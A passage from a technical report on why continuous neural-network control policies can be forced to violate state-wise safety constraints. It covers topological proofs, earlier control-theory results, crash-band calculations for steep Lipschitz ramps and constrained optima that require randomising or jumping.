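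The claim is more accurate as a description of the policies researchers train. In at least four of the eight papers, Berkenkamp, Hazra, Wendl, Cao and their respective colleagues train neural networks to choose continuous actions. Ordinary networks cannot produce a jump on their own, although most of the theorems in the table would permit one.

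## Why a continuous policy can be forced to violate a constraint

If the vehicle may start anywhere from $y=-0.8$ to $y=0.8$, every continuous policy crashes from some starting position. Replacing a jump in the policy with a steep ramp can limit the ramp to a small fraction of starting positions, but it doesn't prevent the crash, however steep the ramp is.

### The proof for the vehicle

The vehicle can move sideways by at most 1 before it reaches the obstacle. To pass below, it must get down to $y=-0.4$, so if it starts above $y=0.6$ it can pass only above. Likewise, if it starts below $y=-0.6$ it can pass only below. From the starts in between, it can pass on either side.

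Let $Y(y_0)$ be the vehicle's height at $x=1$ after a start at $y_0$. Under a Lipschitz policy, $Y$ is a continuous function of $y_0$, as explained below. Suppose the policy were safe from every start. Then $Y(0.8)\ge0.4$ and $Y(-0.8)\le-0.4$, so by the intermediate value theorem $Y(y_0)=0$ for some start between $-0.8$ and $0.8$. From that start the vehicle hits the middle of the obstacle, so the policy cannot be safe from every start.

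A continuous policy crashes from a whole interval of starts, because if $Y$ lies strictly between −0.4 and 0.4 at one start, it also does so at every start close enough to that one. A uniformly random start falls in this interval with positive probability, so the policy fails even the probability-1 version of the state-wise constraint.

The proof needs the outer starts, because vehicles starting at the two ends of the road must pass the obstacle on opposite sides. If all starts lie within 0.5 of the centre, steering at $u=1$ everywhere is a safe continuous policy, since even a vehicle starting at $y_0=-0.5$ reaches 0.5 in time to pass above.

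This policy steers far more than it needs to. Suppose the starts are uniform between −0.5 and 0.5, and steering is measured by the sideways distance travelled before the obstacle. The least-steering policy moves the vehicle by $0.4-|y_0|$ from starts within 0.4 of the centre and not at all from the others, which averages 0.16. Steering at $u=1$ moves it by 1.0. Some continuous policies steer less than that, but a safe one must still pass the obstacle on the same side from every start, since otherwise the intermediate value theorem again implies that some start leads to a crash. If the vehicle passes above, a start at $y_0<0.4$ needs at least $0.4-y_0$, and the average is at least 0.405. A safe continuous policy therefore needs about two and a half times as much steering as the least-steering policy.

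### Zou and colleagues' two theorems

Zou and colleagues prove general versions of both findings, that a continuous policy can be unsafe and that it can be wasteful. They start from the flow map $F_\pi(x_0,t)$, which gives the state reached from starting state $x_0$ after time $t$. If the dynamics and the policy are both Lipschitz, there is exactly one trajectory from each starting state, and the Picard–Lindelöf theorem, a standard result on differential equations, implies that the flow map is continuous in both $x_0$ and $t$. $Y$ is therefore continuous, because it is the lateral part of the flow map at $t=1$.

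Their theorems assume a Lipschitz policy. A policy that is only continuous can produce several trajectories from the same start. By Kneser's theorem, the heights that these trajectories reach at $x=1$ form an interval, and so do the heights reached from all starts together. Therefore, at least one trajectory still hits the obstacle.

Zou and colleagues next collect every state that any run can visit, together with the time of the visit, and call the result the reachable tuple:

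$$\mathcal R=\{(F_\pi(x_0,t),\,t)\;:\;x_0\in X_{\text{init}},\;0\le t\le T\}.$$

They then ask whether loops in this set, meaning paths that end where they began, can shrink. They call a set contractible within a larger one if every loop in the set can shrink continuously to a point without leaving the larger set. A rubber band lying on a table can shrink to a point, but not if it surrounds a nail. As they note, topologists use the word differently. In the usual sense, the whole set must be able to shrink continuously to a point within itself. The surface of a ball isn't contractible in that sense, though it meets Zou and colleagues' definition because any loop on it can slide to one side and shrink to a point.

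Their central lemma has five conditions:

1. The policy is Lipschitz.
2. The dynamics are Lipschitz.
3. Every run stays in the permitted states up to time $T$.
4. Every run is in the goal set at time $T$.
5. The goal set is contractible within the permitted states.

If all five conditions hold, the reachable tuple is contractible within the permitted states (each paired with a time). To prove this, take any loop in the reachable tuple and follow the policy from each of its points until time $T$. The flow map is continuous, so the loop deforms continuously. Every run is safe and reaches the goal set, so the loop never touches a forbidden state and ends inside the goal set, where it can shrink to a point.

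Both theorems are proved by contradiction. Theorem 1, on suboptimality, starts from the best solution without a continuity requirement, in which each starting state has its own plan. If the reachable tuple of that solution contains a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point, no Lipschitz policy can produce that solution. For example, suppose the vehicle also has to return to the centre line after the obstacle. The least-steering runs from $y_0=0.1$ and $y_0=-0.1$ separate in front of the obstacle and meet again behind it. Together with the line of starting states between them, they form a loop around the obstacle. The theorem doesn't quantify how much worse a Lipschitz policy must be.

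Theorem 2, on infeasibility, adds a sixth condition, that the set of starting states contains a loop that cannot shrink to a point without leaving the permitted states. Zou and colleagues state that the problem has no solution when all six hold, but safety and arrival are among the six, so it is clearer to say that the six cannot all hold at once.

A robot, for example, can move in any direction, may start anywhere on a circle around a pillar, and must be in a small dock to one side by time $T$. Under a continuous policy, its positions at time $t$, taken over all starts, form a closed curve. At time 0 this curve encircles the pillar once. The number of times the curve encircles the pillar is always a whole number, so this number can't change while the curve moves continuously without touching the pillar. But at time $T$ the curve lies inside the dock and encircles the pillar zero times. The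 curve must therefore touch the pillar at some moment, so the robot crashes from at least one start.

Neither theorem covers the vehicle as first described. Theorem 2 does not apply because the starts lie on a line segment, where every loop can shrink to a point. Theorem 1 does not apply because the least-steering runs split in front of the obstacle but never meet again behind it, so no loop in their reachable tuple surrounds it. Yet every continuous policy crashes from some start, and the optimum has a jump. A set of starts with a loop that cannot shrink is therefore sufficient but not necessary to rule out a safe continuous policy. Limited steering can also rule one out, by forcing the vehicle to pass the obstacle on one side from some starts and on the other side from others.

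This also affects how widely Theorem 2 applies. Zou and colleagues describe such start sets as common, which is true for a warehouse robot that may begin anywhere around a pillar, but a car that approaches an obstacle along a road starts on one side of it. In their illustration of Theorem 1, a continuous policy stays safe by passing the obstacle on the same side from every start. When a trained continuous policy crashes from the middle of the road, as theirs did, the cause may be that training rewarded the shorter way round on each side. A safe continuous policy is ruled out only if the outer starts are forced to pass the obstacle on opposite sides, as the vehicle's are.

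### Stopping, clocks and memory

The condition that every run must arrive by time $T$ is easy to overlook because Zou and colleagues state it only in their theorems, not in their formal problem, which lists the safety limit as a constraint. Without this condition, the robot near the pillar could follow a constant policy of staying where it is, which is safe but never arrives.

If the vehicle could also choose its forward speed, from 0 to 1, a continuous policy could do much better than that. Suppose the forward speed is 0 while $|y|\le0.4$, is 1 once $|y|\ge0.5$, and varies linearly in between. The vehicle also moves sideways at $u=y$, away from the centre line, with this motion fading to zero between $|y|=0.5$ and $|y|=0.6$. This policy is Lipschitz, and it is safe from every start because the vehicle advances only when it is clear of the obstacle. The vehicle gets past the obstacle from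 every start except $y_0=0$, where it never moves.

A vehicle that starts near the centre line takes a long time to get clear. Its distance from the line grows like $|y_0|e^t$, so it needs about 6 time units from $y_0=0.001$ and about 13 from $y_0=0.000001$. If the deadline is 10, a vehicle that starts within about 0.00002 of the line will miss it. A continuous policy that can stop the vehicle must therefore either crash from some starts or be late from some starts. If the vehicle can't stop, because it is an aeroplane or has a fixed forward speed, a continuous policy must crash from some starts.

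Whether a continuous policy can be forced to violate the constraint also depends on the shape of the goal set. If the robot near the pillar only has to get away from it, the goal set surrounds the pillar and is not contractible. A policy of driving straight outward is then continuous and safe, and it reaches the goal on time from every start.

A continuous policy can still be forced to violate the constraint if it depends on time as well as the state. Suppose $\pi(x,t)$ is Lipschitz in the state and continuous in time. All runs begin at time 0, so the state at any later time is still a continuous function of the starting state, and both the intermediate-value proof and the counting of turns around the pillar still hold. In the vehicle example, the state already includes the time, because $x=t$. Both arguments also apply to a recurrent network that always starts with the same memory and updates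 it continuously, because the memory only adds variables to the state. They apply to a policy that acts in discrete steps too, as long as the vehicle holds each action until the next step and must not touch the obstacle in between.

This seems to conflict with a well-known result in control theory. Sontag explains in *Stability and Stabilization* (1999) that time-varying policies can often do what no continuous policy of the state alone can. For example, if some choice of actions brings a one-dimensional system to rest at a target from each start, then a continuous time-varying policy can do so too. It alternates between two policies, each of which moves the system the wrong way in some region. This region shifts back and forth, and the system spends so little time in it that it makes more progress elsewhere than it loses there.

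The trick works because moving the wrong way briefly does little harm, but under a state-wise constraint, entering the obstacle even briefly is a violation.

### The same problem in three dimensions

Zou and colleagues' theorems require a loop in the permitted states that cannot shrink to a point while staying within those states. This makes the theorems weaker in three dimensions. For example, if a drone must avoid a ball hanging in the air, any loop around the ball can slide over the top and shrink to a point, so neither theorem applies.

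The obstruction remains, however. If the drone can start anywhere on a sphere around the ball and must be in a small dock by time $T$, its possible positions at time $t$ form a closed surface. The number of times this surface wraps around the ball is again a whole number that can't change without contact. It is 1 at the start and 0 in the dock, so a continuous policy must crash from some start. Zou and colleagues' proof covers this case with a small change, which is to carry forward and shrink the whole set of starts at once instead of one loop at a time.

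Berkane, Bisoffi and Dimarogonas (2019), in *A Hybrid Controller for Obstacle Avoidance in an n-dimensional Euclidean Space*, state the corresponding limit for a spherical obstacle in two or more dimensions. No policy that is a continuous function of the state can both avoid the obstacle and make the goal stable and attractive from every permitted start. In one dimension, the task is impossible for any policy because there is no way around an obstacle on a line.

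The problem also arises for the drone even when, as with the vehicle, the starts do not surround anything. Suppose the drone flies forward at speed 1 towards a drum of radius 0.4, whose axis lies along the direction of flight and whose front is one time unit away. The drone can move sideways in any direction at up to speed 1, and its starts fill a disc of radius 0.8 centred on the drum's axis. From a start on the rim of the disc, it can't pass the drum on the exact opposite side, because that would take 1.2 units of sideways movement and it can move at most 1 unit sideways before reaching the drum.

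Suppose a continuous policy were safe from every start, and consider the direction from the axis to the drone as it passes the drum. For starts on the rim of the disc, this passing direction is never opposite to the start's own direction from the axis, so it turns once as the start goes once around the rim. As the circle of starts shrinks towards the centre of the disc, the passing direction varies continuously, so the number of turns must stay at 1. But when the circle has shrunk to a single point, the number of turns is 0. This is a contradiction, so under any continuous policy some start leads to a crash. The argument extends the use of the intermediate value theorem from a line of starts to a disc.

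### Whether noise in the action helps

Reinforcement learning often trains policies that add Gaussian noise to a continuous mean action. Zou and colleagues' theorems are about deterministic policies, so they don't settle whether this noise would prevent the crash by pushing the vehicle off the centre line. The following derivation is this report's own.

Suppose the vehicle chooses a new lateral speed every 0.1 time units,

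$$u_k=\operatorname{clip}\big(\mu(s_k)+\sigma(s_k)\,\varepsilon_k\big),$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are continuous functions of the state $s_k$, the $\varepsilon_k$ are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, and clip cuts the speed off at −1 and 1.

If $\sigma$ is positive everywhere, noise makes the state-wise constraint harder to satisfy. The ten speeds chosen on the way to the obstacle can then be close to any sequence of values between −1 and 1, and from every start some of these sequences lead into the obstacle. The policy therefore has some risk of hitting the obstacle from every start, including those from which it was safe without noise.

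Letting $\sigma$ fall to zero wherever noise could do harm doesn't prevent crashes either. With the ten draws fixed in advance, each step takes $y$ to $y+0.1u_k$, which is a continuous function of $y$, so the height at $x=1$ is a continuous function of the start. The clipping keeps the lateral speed within its limit, so starts beyond 0.6 on either side can still get past on only one side. The intermediate value theorem applies as before, and for these ten draws an interval of starts leads to a crash.

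The same holds for every other set of draws, although the interval may lie elsewhere. If the start is uniformly random and independent of the noise, the crash probability is the length of the set of crashing starts, averaged over the draws and divided by 1.6, the length of the whole range. This average is positive because every length is positive. The policy therefore has a positive chance of crashing from each start in some set of positive probability, so no noise of this kind makes it safe with probability 1.

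Noise spreads the risk over more starting positions. Suppose the vehicle draws one lateral speed at the start and keeps it, with mean $\mu=0$ at the centre and $\mu=0.6$ at $y_0=0.3$. Without noise, it always crashes from the centre and never from 0.3. With a standard deviation of $\sigma=0.4$, it crashes in 68% of runs from the centre and about 10% from 0.3.

A policy that chooses randomly between two distinct actions can be safe even when its action probabilities vary continuously with the state. Suppose the vehicle steers at either 0.5 or −0.5 before the obstacle, and the probability of steering up rises linearly from 0 at $y=-0.01$ to 1 at $y=0.01$. After one step of 0.1 time units, the vehicle is at least 0.04 from the centre line, on the side it steered towards, so it keeps steering the same way. It ends at least 0.49 from the centre line, so it is safe from every start in every run.

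The action probabilities in this policy change continuously with the state, but for a fixed random draw the action jumps as $y$ changes, so the derivation above does not apply. The policy also works only if each choice lasts long enough to carry the vehicle away from the centre. If it drew a new direction every instant, the upward and downward choices would average out near the centre line, and it would behave like a continuous policy.

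### An older result in control theory

Control theorists described the mechanism behind policy bifurcation long before Zou and colleagues, who write that, to the best of their knowledge, they are the first to identify it. Sontag gives the example of a dog trying to reach a cat on the other side of a rectangular obstacle. Somewhere in the plane, the dog has to make a discontinuous decision to go left or right. Sontag calls this "fairly obvious" and traces it to a theorem by the mathematician John Milnor. Milnor showed that the set of starting points from which a continuous system settles at a stable resting point can always be stretched smoothly into the whole of ordinary space, so it can't have a hole. The plane without the rectangle has a hole, so no continuous policy can bring the dog to the cat from every point outside the rectangle.

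Roboticists were working around this limit in the 1980s. *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987) used topology to study the extent to which a robot can navigate by moving downhill on an artificial landscape. Koditschek and Rimon (1990), in *Robot Navigation Functions on Manifolds with Boundary*, constructed such landscapes for spaces of any dimension with spherical obstacles, and for any space that can be deformed into one of these. *Navigation function in the sense of Rimon-Koditschek* defines a navigation function as a smooth landscape that has its only local minimum at the goal and reaches the same maximum height everywhere along the edges of the obstacles. At any other flat spot, its curvature must not vanish in any direction.

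A robot that always moves downhill on such a landscape follows a continuous policy and never hits an obstacle, but it can get stuck at a saddle point, which is low in one direction and high in another, like a mountain pass. In a round arena with $n$ obstacles, the landscape has at least $n$ saddle points. A robot that starts on the ridge leading to one ends up there instead of at the goal. As Berkane and colleagues note, these failing starts have measure zero, so a randomly placed robot almost surely reaches the goal. *N-dimensional Convex Obstacle Avoidance using Hybrid Feedback Control (Extended version)* (2024) describes this as the best result possible for a continuous policy that depends only on the state. The braking policy above involves the same tradeoff, with $y=0$ as the ridge.

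*Robust hybrid controllers for continuous-time systems with applications to obstacle avoidance* (Sanfelice, Messina and colleagues, 2006) divides a vehicle's starting points into those from which it passes above an obstacle and those from which it passes below, and studies what happens where the two sets meet. In one simulation, the goal is at (3, 0), a small round obstacle is at (1, 0), and the vehicle moves downhill on a smooth function of position. It reaches the goal from (0, −0.01) and from (0.1, 0.05), passing on opposite sides of the obstacle, but it doesn't move from the saddle point between them. The paper also shows that if the controller has a jump, tiny measurement errors can keep the vehicle near that jump.

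Zou and colleagues' claim is therefore too strong as stated, and they cite none of these works among their 30 references. Their theorems still differ usefully from the older ones. Milnor's theorem is about systems that settle at a goal and stay there, whereas Zou and colleagues require only that every run be in the goal set at time $T$, so their result also covers a car that drives through the goal and carries on. Theorem 1 also shows that requiring continuity can rule out the best policy even when a safe continuous policy exists. Zou and colleagues also brought the problem to researchers who train neural-network policies.

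### Jumps that no physical obstacle forces

Brockett's condition is often cited alongside these results, but it holds for a different reason. The control theorist Roger Brockett proved in 1983 that, in any number of dimensions, a continuous policy can hold a system at a point only if the system is capable of every small velocity near that point. In one dimension, this follows from the intermediate value theorem. To hold the system at 0, the policy must give it a positive velocity to the left of 0 and a negative velocity to the right. If the velocity changes continuously, it takes every small value in between.

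A shopping cart fails the test, as Sontag explains. It can roll forward and back and turn, but it can't slide sideways, even slowly. So no continuous policy that depends only on the state can make the cart settle at a given spot facing a given way, though a person could manoeuvre it there from anywhere. Sontag calls such limits "virtual obstacles". Unlike a real obstacle, this one can be overcome by a policy that also varies with time. The mathematician Jean-Michel Coron proved that such policies work for a broad class of systems that stay still when no control acts on them.

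Kvalheim and Koditschek (2021), in *Necessary conditions for feedback stabilization and safety*, turn Brockett's condition into a test for safety that involves no goal. Their example is a wheeled robot that films an experiment. It must stay within a set range of distances from the experiment, keep its camera pointed within 90 degrees of it, and avoid $n$ obstacles. Like the cart, it can't move sideways. Safety here has a strict sense, which requires the robot to move immediately into the interior of the permitted region from any point on its edge. They prove that for $n\ge1$ no continuous policy with unique trajectories keeps the robot safe in this sense.

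The proof uses the Euler characteristic, which for a flat region in one piece is 1 minus the number of holes. The robot's permitted states have the same Euler characteristic as a disc with $n+1$ holes, which is $-n$. If a continuous velocity field points inward all along the edge of a region whose Euler characteristic isn't zero, the field must be zero somewhere inside. Subtracting a very slow sideways slide from the robot's velocity gives a field that still points inward at the edge, so this field is zero somewhere. The robot's own velocity there must equal the slide, which is impossible because the robot can't slide sideways.

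The strict condition requires the robot to move inward from the edge of the permitted region. A robot that never moves therefore fails this test, even though it satisfies an ordinary state-wise constraint by staying in the region. The test does not rule out a continuous policy in a round arena with a single pillar, since a disc with one hole has Euler characteristic 0. Zou and colleagues' Theorem 2 rules one out if the robot must also reach a dock, but neither result is a special case of the other.

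De Sa and Ames (2026), in *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions*, extend this approach to control barrier functions and no longer assume unique trajectories. One of their examples has no obstacle or goal. A point at position $x$ in the plane moves with velocity $x+u$, must stay in the disc of radius 1, and has to choose an action $u$ of length exactly 1. A valid barrier function exists, but at the edge of the disc the only action that keeps the point inside is $u=-x$, which cancels the outward drift. As $x$ goes once around the edge, this action makes one full turn. By the same argument as for the drone and the drum, the action must jump somewhere as this circle of positions shrinks to the centre. The policy $u=-x/|x|$ satisfies the barrier inequality everywhere and jumps only at the centre.

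Every loop in that disc can shrink to a single point, so Zou and colleagues' theorems do not apply to it. The hole is in the set of actions, which excludes everything inside the unit circle, including $u=0$. If those actions were allowed too, the continuous policy $u=-x$ would hold the moving point still everywhere.

De Sa and Ames also prove that a smooth safe policy exists, so no jump is needed, under three conditions. The velocity must depend linearly on the action, apart from a fixed drift. The action can be any vector. There must also be a barrier function whose inequality can be satisfied with a margin by some action at every state. Because of the margin, an action that satisfies the inequality at one state also satisfies it at nearby states, so one can cover the safe region with small patches, choose an action for each, and blend the actions smoothly where patches overlap. The blended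 actions are safe because the inequality is linear in the action, so a weighted average of actions that satisfy it also satisfies it. The vehicle at $y=0$ and $x=0.6$ has no such margin. It can still get past the obstacle by steering at 1 or at −1, but the average of the two takes it straight into the obstacle.

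## How often a steep continuous policy fails

If a steep ramp replaces the jump, the vehicle still crashes from some starts, though these may be too few to matter. How often it crashes depends on how steep the ramp is and where the vehicle actually starts.

### The width of the crash band

The policy $u=Ky$, clipped to the range from −1 to 1, is continuous with Lipschitz constant $K$. It steers the vehicle away from the centre line, and does so harder the further out the vehicle is. Until $|y|$ reaches $1/K$, the height obeys $\dot y=Ky$, so a vehicle that starts at $y_0$ is at $y_0e^{Kt}$ after time $t$. After that, the vehicle moves outward at full speed. It crashes if it is less than 0.4 from the centre line at $t=1$.

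If $K\le2.5$, a borderline vehicle reaches 0.4 before the clipping matters, so the half-width $b$ of the band of crashing starts satisfies $be^K=0.4$. For a larger $K$, the vehicle covers the last $0.4-1/K$ at speed 1, which leaves $0.6+1/K$ time units in which to grow from $b$ to $1/K$. Therefore

$$b=0.4\,e^{-K}\ \text{ if } K\le2.5,\qquad b=\tfrac1K\,e^{-(0.6K+1)}\ \text{ if } K\ge2.5 .$$

For starts drawn uniformly between −0.8 and 0.8, the crash probability is $b/0.8$. The last column gives the number of random starts needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one crash.

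| $K$ | Half-width of the band | Crash probability | Random starts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.068 | 43 |
| 10 | 0.000091 | 0.00011 | about 26,000 |
| 100 | 3 × 10⁻²⁹ | 4 × 10⁻²⁹ | about 7 × 10²⁸ |

The objection's arithmetic is correct. The band shrinks exponentially as the ramp gets steeper, and at $K=100$ it is far narrower than a proton if the unit of length is a metre.

The band shrinks that fast only because the vehicle corrects its steering continuously, so any growth in a small displacement immediately speeds up its further growth. Suppose the vehicle instead holds each action for 0.1 time units. With $K=10$, each step then doubles a small displacement, and seven doublings followed by three steps at full speed take a vehicle from 0.00078 to 0.4. The band is more than eight times as wide as before. With $K=100$, its half-width is about 5 × 10⁻⁹, which is 20 orders of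 magnitude larger than in the table. If the vehicle sets its lateral speed once and keeps it, the half-width is $0.4/(1+K)$, or 0.036 for $K=10$.

No policy with the same Lipschitz constant crashes less often than the clipped ramp, at least for $K$ above about 1.4. The two ends of the crash band must be 0.8 apart when they reach the obstacle. Two vehicles a distance $d$ apart can separate at a rate of at most $Kd$, because of the Lipschitz constant, and at most 2, because of the speed limit. Under the clipped ramp, vehicles that start at the two ends of the crash band separate at the smaller of these two rates at every moment. For $K$ below about 1.4, steering at $u=1$ from everywhere is better, because it crashes only from starts near one edge of the road, below −0.6, which are one in eight.

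### Which guarantees fail, and why tests miss it

With $K=10$, a crash has a cost of at most 0.5, so the expected cost is below 0.00006. The policy meets an expected-cost budget of 0.001 and a 0.1% limit on the probability of a violation. But it violates the state-wise constraint, whether that constraint must hold from every start or only with probability 1, and raising $K$ does not change this.

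Random testing is a poor way to find such a band. When $K=10$, a test of 1,000 random starts misses it 89% of the time. If $n$ random starts produce no crash, we can conclude with 95% confidence only that the crash probability is below about $3/n$. Bisection works much better. It begins with one start from which the vehicle passes above and one from which it passes below. It then repeatedly runs the vehicle from the midpoint and keeps the half whose endpoints still lead to passes on opposite sides. For $K=10$ this finds a crash within 14 midpoints, wherever the band lies on the road.

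Zou and colleagues ran into this problem. In their main simulated task, a car must get round a stationary obstacle and return to its path. They trained one policy whose output can jump and one continuous policy, using distributional soft actor-critic (DSAC), a standard algorithm that learns the whole distribution of returns, for the continuous one. In tests during training from a limited number of random starts, the two had similar returns and appeared to respect the constraint. They then ran both from lateral positions of +0.01, 0 and −0.01 m. The policy that can jump switched sides over those two centimetres. The continuous policy changed its steering gradually, which they report led to violations.

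They concede that the failing states are "a minute fraction of the overall state space", on a sub-centimetre scale, and say this is why earlier studies had not noticed the failures. They still consider a nonzero probability of failure unacceptable where safety is critical.

Their experiment with a real robot suggests that the band can be wide enough to hit by accident. A wheeled warehouse robot drove at 0.3 m/s towards a square obstacle. Under the continuous policy, it avoided the obstacle when it started to one side but collided when it started from a central position. Nobody can place a robot to within a ten-thousandth of a millimetre, so the trained network's ramp was probably much less steep than $K=100$. The ability of networks to represent very steep ramps is weak evidence that training produces them.

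### The case that the failure is negligible

In *Convergence of Neural Network Policies for Risk–Reward Optimization*, Chen and Dang (2026) prove a version of the objection for problems in finance. Their test case is a retiree drawing down a pension. The best withdrawal tends to jump between the smallest and largest permitted amounts as wealth changes. They show that as a continuous network grows and trains on more simulated markets, the best value it achieves converges to the true optimum. The jump doesn't prevent this convergence as long as, under the optimal policy, wealth has zero probability of landing exactly on the jump at each decision.

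Their proof encloses the jumps in a small open set. A large enough network can match the best rule as closely as required outside that set. It may be badly wrong inside, but the set can be chosen so that wealth is rarely in it. Similarly, when the vehicle starts uniformly at random, its expected cost falls towards zero as $K$ grows.

None of this helps with a guarantee that must hold from every starting state. Chen and Dang note that uniform approximation is the wrong notion for a discontinuous policy. If the best action jumps from −0.4 to 0.4 at a point, every continuous policy is wrong by at least 0.4 somewhere near that point. Their theorem also assumes a single fixed starting wealth, so its condition excludes a retiree who starts exactly at a jump, as a vehicle at $y_0=0$ does.

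They also assume that training finds the best network of a given size. *Deep Hedging Under Non-Convexity* (2025), also about finance, gives a reason to doubt this. When two good actions have a worse one between them, the training objective may have several peaks, and gradient methods can settle on one that isn't the highest.

Some evidence from robotics suggests that smooth networks handle switches well enough. *Much Ado About Noising* (Pan, Anantharaman et al., 2025) studied policies that imitate demonstrations on 28 benchmarks. It compared policies that output one action with generative policies, which sample from a learned distribution and so could in principle choose "left" or "right" without blending them. In a task that involves pushing a T-shaped block, the sampled actions formed a single cluster on one side, even where going around the block to the left or right was equivalent. Averaging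 64 sampled actions would fail if half went each way, but it lowered the success rate only from 0.97 to 0.95.

Pan and colleagues attribute this to sparse data. Nearly identical observations with conflicting actions are rare, so a network has room to fit a steep transition between them. They measured policy Lipschitz constants from 0.20 to about 14, depending on the task and method. These are averages over 100 states, so a policy with a low average can still be very steep at one switch. The benchmarks also measure success rather than compliance with a state-wise constraint. When a policy already fails in 3% of runs, they would not detect one extra failure in 9,000 runs.

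Smooth switching can be the safer choice when the task doesn't force a jump in the policy. AutoSafe, the system that blends a learned action with a backup action, had no violations across five training runs on each of four simulated tasks. With an abrupt switch to the backup, Cao and colleagues counted an average of 50 violations on the quadrotor task. AutoSafe learns how sharply the backup should take over, and it still gives the backup full control at the safety boundary. But in its basic form it keeps the system inside an ellipsoid around a target. The ellipsoid has no hole, so the policy never has to choose between passing left or right of an obstacle. The result is therefore good evidence for smooth intervention but provides little evidence about tasks with obstacles.

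### Starts on the symmetry line

The figure of one crash in about 9,000 starts depends on the starts being uniformly distributed, and real ones may not be. A car that keeps to the middle of its lane will meet an obstacle there from close to the worst possible position. *Imitation Learning of Avoidance Modes for Efficient Multimodal Model Predictive Control* (2026) treats this as an ordinary planning problem, in which the reference path is a straight centreline through moving traffic and the planner has to decide on which side to pass each obstacle.

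Suppose the vehicle's starting positions are normally distributed around the centre line with standard deviation 0.01. With $K=10$, the crash probability rises from 0.011% to 0.73%, about one start in 137. Doubling $K$ to 20 reduces it to about one in 110,000. Clustering the starts near the centre line therefore makes crashes much more common, but a steeper ramp can more than offset the increase.

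Some switches lie in states where vehicles do not tend to be. In Zou and colleagues' second task, another vehicle approaches from the left, and the car must either accelerate to pass ahead or slow down to let it go first. The dangerous states depend on the relative timing of the two vehicles, and there is no obvious reason for traffic to concentrate in them.

Average failure rates are irrelevant if an adversary can place an obstacle exactly in line with the vehicle, because this causes a crash at every $K$. A steeper policy helps if the adversary is less precise. When the placement is off by a uniformly random amount of up to 0.001 in either direction, the attack succeeds about 9% of the time against $K=10$ and about once in 9,000 attempts against $K=20$.

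### Reasons to keep the ramp shallow

Increasing $K$ lowers the risk of failure without eliminating it, but a steeper policy also magnifies small errors in its input. An error of 0.01 in the measured position changes the steering by 0.02 when $K=2$ and by as much as 1 when $K=100$.

Shin, Cha and colleagues (2025) explain in *Spectral Normalization for Lipschitz-Constrained Policies on Learning Humanoid Locomotion* that simulators often let motors respond instantly, so policies learn to rely on rapid torque changes that real motors cannot follow, and the robot shakes. To prevent this, they divide each layer's weight matrix by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. Each layer, and so the whole network, then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. A coefficient on the last layer sets the network's final limit.

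In simulation, tightening the limit from 1.0 to 0.2 cut the average change in torque between steps from 21.3 to 9.3 and raised the tracking error slightly, from 0.0035 to 0.0039. At 0.1 the policy failed to learn. On the real robot, the unrestricted policy vibrated and could not walk. The policy with a limit of 0.2 walked steadily, but its forward-walking error was about twice that of a rival method that penalises steepness during training.

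*Neural-ESO* (2026) similarly reports that an intermediate Lipschitz limit worked best for a controller with a learned component. Mean tracking error was 2.73 cm at a limit of 0.2, 0.37 cm at 1.0 and 1.43 cm at 2.0. Under unfamiliar conditions, the best limit fell to 0.5. These limits are not equivalent to values of $K$ for the vehicle, because they depend on how each system scales its inputs and outputs. The errors also do not measure how many starts end in a crash. The results show that engineers who tune for tracking and vibration have good reason to choose a modest limit, but that tuning would not reveal a narrow crash band.

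Certification also favors a small Lipschitz constant. *Robust Behavior Cloning Via Global Lipschitz Regularization* (2025) uses a policy's Lipschitz constant to bound how much performance it can lose when an adversary disturbs its observations, and acknowledges that keeping the constant small reduces ordinary performance. A small constant also reduces the computation needed for the grid check of Berkenkamp and colleagues. In the earlier example, $K=100$ would need a grid about 25 times finer than $K=2$.

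With a limit of $K=2$, the vehicle crashes from at least 6.8% of uniform starts. A slow motor alone would not make these crashes inevitable. Suppose the lateral speed starts at zero and can change by at most 2 per time unit. A vehicle that starts on the centre line and steers to one side reaches full speed after 0.5 time units. By the time it meets the obstacle, it has moved 0.75 sideways, which is more than enough to clear it. The motor can follow the ramp $u=Ky$ exactly only up to $K=2$, but it can also carry out a policy that jumps between accelerating up and accelerating down.

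Letting the limit vary can soften the tradeoff. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) notes that a global constant cannot suit every region and can exclude the optimal solution. *Redesigning Regularization for Effective Policy Smoothing* (2026) makes the same point and describes a method for penalising steepness locally, by comparing the policy's output at each state with its output at nearby states. *Task-Specified Compliance Bounds for Humanoids via Lipschitz-Constrained Policies* (2026) observes that earlier work on humanoids mostly used one limit for all directions, to damp oscillation.

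A steepness limit chosen region by region could leave the vehicle's policy steep near the centre line and gentle elsewhere. A uniform penalty on local steepness would tend to flatten the ramp that keeps the crash band narrow, since the penalty is largest there. Zou and colleagues avoid this tradeoff by capping the Lipschitz constant of their network at 1.0 and getting the jump from a final step that selects one of two smooth candidate actions.

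## Constrained optima that must randomise or jump

Like an obstacle, a limit on expected cost can by itself force a jump, even in a problem with a single decision.

Suppose a machine runs once at a power setting $a$ between 0 and 1. It earns a reward of $a^2$ and burns $a$ units of fuel, and the budget is 1/2 unit of fuel on average. The best deterministic policy is $a=1/2$, which earns 1/4. Choosing between full power and off by a fair coin toss burns the same amount of fuel on average but earns an average of 1/2. No policy within the budget earns more, because $a^2\le a$ at every setting, so the expected reward cannot exceed the expected fuel use.

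The coin flip earns more than the fixed setting because the reward is convex, which here means that the machine earns more per unit of fuel at higher power. With the concave reward $\sqrt a$, the fixed setting $a=1/2$ would earn about 0.71 and the coin flip only 0.5.

### A state that serves as the coin

Now let the policy observe a state $s$, uniformly random between 0 and 1, that affects neither the reward nor the fuel. The deterministic rule "full power if $s\ge1/2$, otherwise off" earns 1/2 and burns 1/2 on average, the same as the coin, but it jumps at $s=1/2$.

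A continuous policy can replace the jump with a ramp that climbs from 0 to 1 with slope $L$, centred on $s=1/2$. The ramp is $1/L$ wide, so $L$ must be at least 1. By symmetry the average fuel use is still 1/2. Along the ramp $a^2$ averages 1/3, so the expected reward is

$$\Big(\tfrac12-\tfrac1{2L}\Big)+\tfrac1L\cdot\tfrac13=\tfrac12-\tfrac1{6L}.$$

This is about 0.333 for $L=1$, 0.483 for $L=10$ and 0.498 for $L=100$, and no feasible policy with the same Lipschitz constant earns more. No continuous policy earns exactly 1/2 within the budget, because it would need $a^2=a$ at every state, so the power would always be 0 or 1. A continuous policy with only those two values is constant, so it either earns nothing or uses twice the budget.

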